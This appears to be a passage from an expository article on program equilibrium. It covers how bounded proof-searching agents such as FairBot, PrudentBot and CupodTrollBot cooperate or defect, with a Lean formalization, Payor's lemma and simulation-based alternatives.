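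Critch considers an objection from causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its effects. If the two programs run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time, neither answer affects the other, so it might seem that one FairBot should print "defect" and collect 3. But no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it, since FairBot would have had to prove something false. As in the five-and-ten problem, the difficulty is saying what would have happened if a program had done something its code rules out.

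### How large k has to be

The theorem does not give a value for the threshold k̂. Levine listed this as an open problem in September 2026, asking how long the shortest proof of φ can be when there is a k-symbol proof that φ is true if provable. A designer could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants, even for just one standard system, to work out how large a limit FairBot needs.

To get an explicit k̂ using Critch's approach, someone would first have to choose a specific proof system and a way of encoding proofs as numbers. They would then have to show that the system itself can prove the length comparisons the theorem relies on, such as the one in step 1. Levine also suggests a more modest experiment, programming a bounded proof search in a weak system and recording the smallest k at which two given agents cooperate. He asks whether this k grows polynomially with the length of the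 agents' code.

Duclaux and colleagues have since done part of this work by proving that in their system, a version of ordinary arithmetic, E(k) can be a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough for the bounded theorem, because the argument applies E only to proofs that are very short compared with k. They did not compute any thresholds. Even ignoring constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k exceeds about 3.5 × 10³². The true threshold may be far lower, since the degree-16 polynomial is only an upper bound on what checking a proof requires.

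### Checking the results in Lean

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, as DIMCID shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their theory in Lean, whose kernel checked every step. The earlier *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes a Lean library of nine programs. An automated pipeline re-proved 40 of the 45 outcomes without help.

The new library has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by Anthropic's Claude models over about two months. About 96,000 of the lines are for the polynomial bound on E. A reader who trusts Lean and an existing library of logic has to check only ten definitions to know what the theorems mean. The new library proves the bounded Löb theorem and shows that two FairBots cooperate. It also settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings of 12 programs, counting each program's pairing with itself.

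One of the settled cases is FairBotₖ against CupodBot with the same limit, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other. Duclaux and colleagues set up their proof system so that the same exchange turns every proof into another of equal length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit. This result depends on the choice of proof system, because, as Critch and colleagues pointed out, the symmetry argument fails if the proof checker treats the two actions differently.

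### Proving that a search fails

In the nine undecided pairings, one program has to prove that another program's search fails. A simple example is CupodTrollBot against FairBotₖ. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. FairBotₖ is not CupodBot, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. But FairBotₖ will cooperate only if it can prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates. To do that, it has to show, in at most k symbols, that the false statement "FairBotₖ is CupodBot" has no proof of at most k symbols.

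Such a proof is sometimes too long for the agent to find. One example is a program that searches all proofs of at most k symbols for one showing that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, the search fails, because finding such a proof would make the program cooperate and the proved statement would then be false. The program therefore defects, but the shortest proof that it does so has more than k symbols.

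The undecided pairings depend on Con(n), the statement that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols, introduced in the discussion of Gödel's speed-up theorem. A contradiction implies every statement, so if the system could prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols, CupodTrollBot's search would succeed. A proof that the search fails therefore also establishes Con(n) for an n slightly below k. Duclaux and colleagues show that if FairBotₖ can find its proof, the system proves this Con(n) in only slightly more than k symbols.

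Nobody knows whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols. Friedman and Pudlák's theorem requires at least n^ε symbols, but ε may be well below 1, so this doesn't settle the question. Pudlák also showed that for theories of this kind, some polynomial number of symbols is enough. FairBot could therefore prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates if its limit were sufficiently larger than CupodTrollBot's. The case of equal limits remains open.

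The answer matters most for PrudentBot, which Bárász and his colleagues designed to take advantage of programs that always cooperate. It cooperates if it proves both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. The original version uses a stronger proof system for the second proof. The bounded version uses the same system for both proofs, within its limit of k symbols. In the table, C means cooperate and D means defect. Each entry lists the move of the program at the top of the column first, and k is large.

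| Opponent | FairBotₖ | PrudentBotₖ |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | C, C | D, C |
| Always defects | D, D | D, D |
| FairBotₖ | C, C | undecided: D, D or C, C |
| PrudentBotₖ | undecided: D, D or C, C | undecided: D, D or C, C |
| CupodTrollBot | undecided: D, C or C, C | D, C |

A larger limit would let one PrudentBot verify that the other's search fails, but they cannot both have the larger limit.

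### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

James Payor found a shorter route to cooperation. Let x be the statement "everyone cooperates", and suppose that each agent cooperates if it can prove "if □x, then x". The system then proves that □(if □x, then x) implies x, and this is enough to prove x:

1. If x is true, then "if □x, then x" is true as well, whatever □x is.
2. So if x has a proof, "if □x, then x" also has one.
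3. By the agents' rule, everyone then cooperates. This proves "if □x, then x".
4. The agents can find this proof, so they cooperate.

This proof needs no specially constructed sentence ψ, unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, and is about a third as long when written out in full. It also extends easily to groups. The behaviour it produces may not be new, though. *Is there only one FairBot?* treats Payor's condition as an equivalent definition of FairBot, so the gain is a shorter proof. A bounded agent would still need limits large enough for each step.

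Programs can also cooperate by simulation, without proving anything. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulated copies cooperates outright. Every program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both players always cooperate. With ε = 0.05, the chain has about 20 levels on average.

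However, a defector can exploit the program with probability ε. With Critch's payoffs and ε = 0.05, a program that always defects gets 1.1 on average against it, well below the 2 it would get by cooperating, so the incentive to cooperate remains. FairBot is never exploited if its proof system is sound, but trying every string of k symbols takes time exponential in k. According to Levine, supporters of simulation also consider it more robust.

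Critch and colleagues reply that FairBot can search for proofs in any order, not just alphabetically, because the theorem still holds. If the designers put the known proof of cooperation first on the list, both programs can check it and cooperate in a fraction of a second. But then the designers have done the searching, and the proof has to fit the code of both programs. Programs have to do more searching on their own if they are allowed to differ more.
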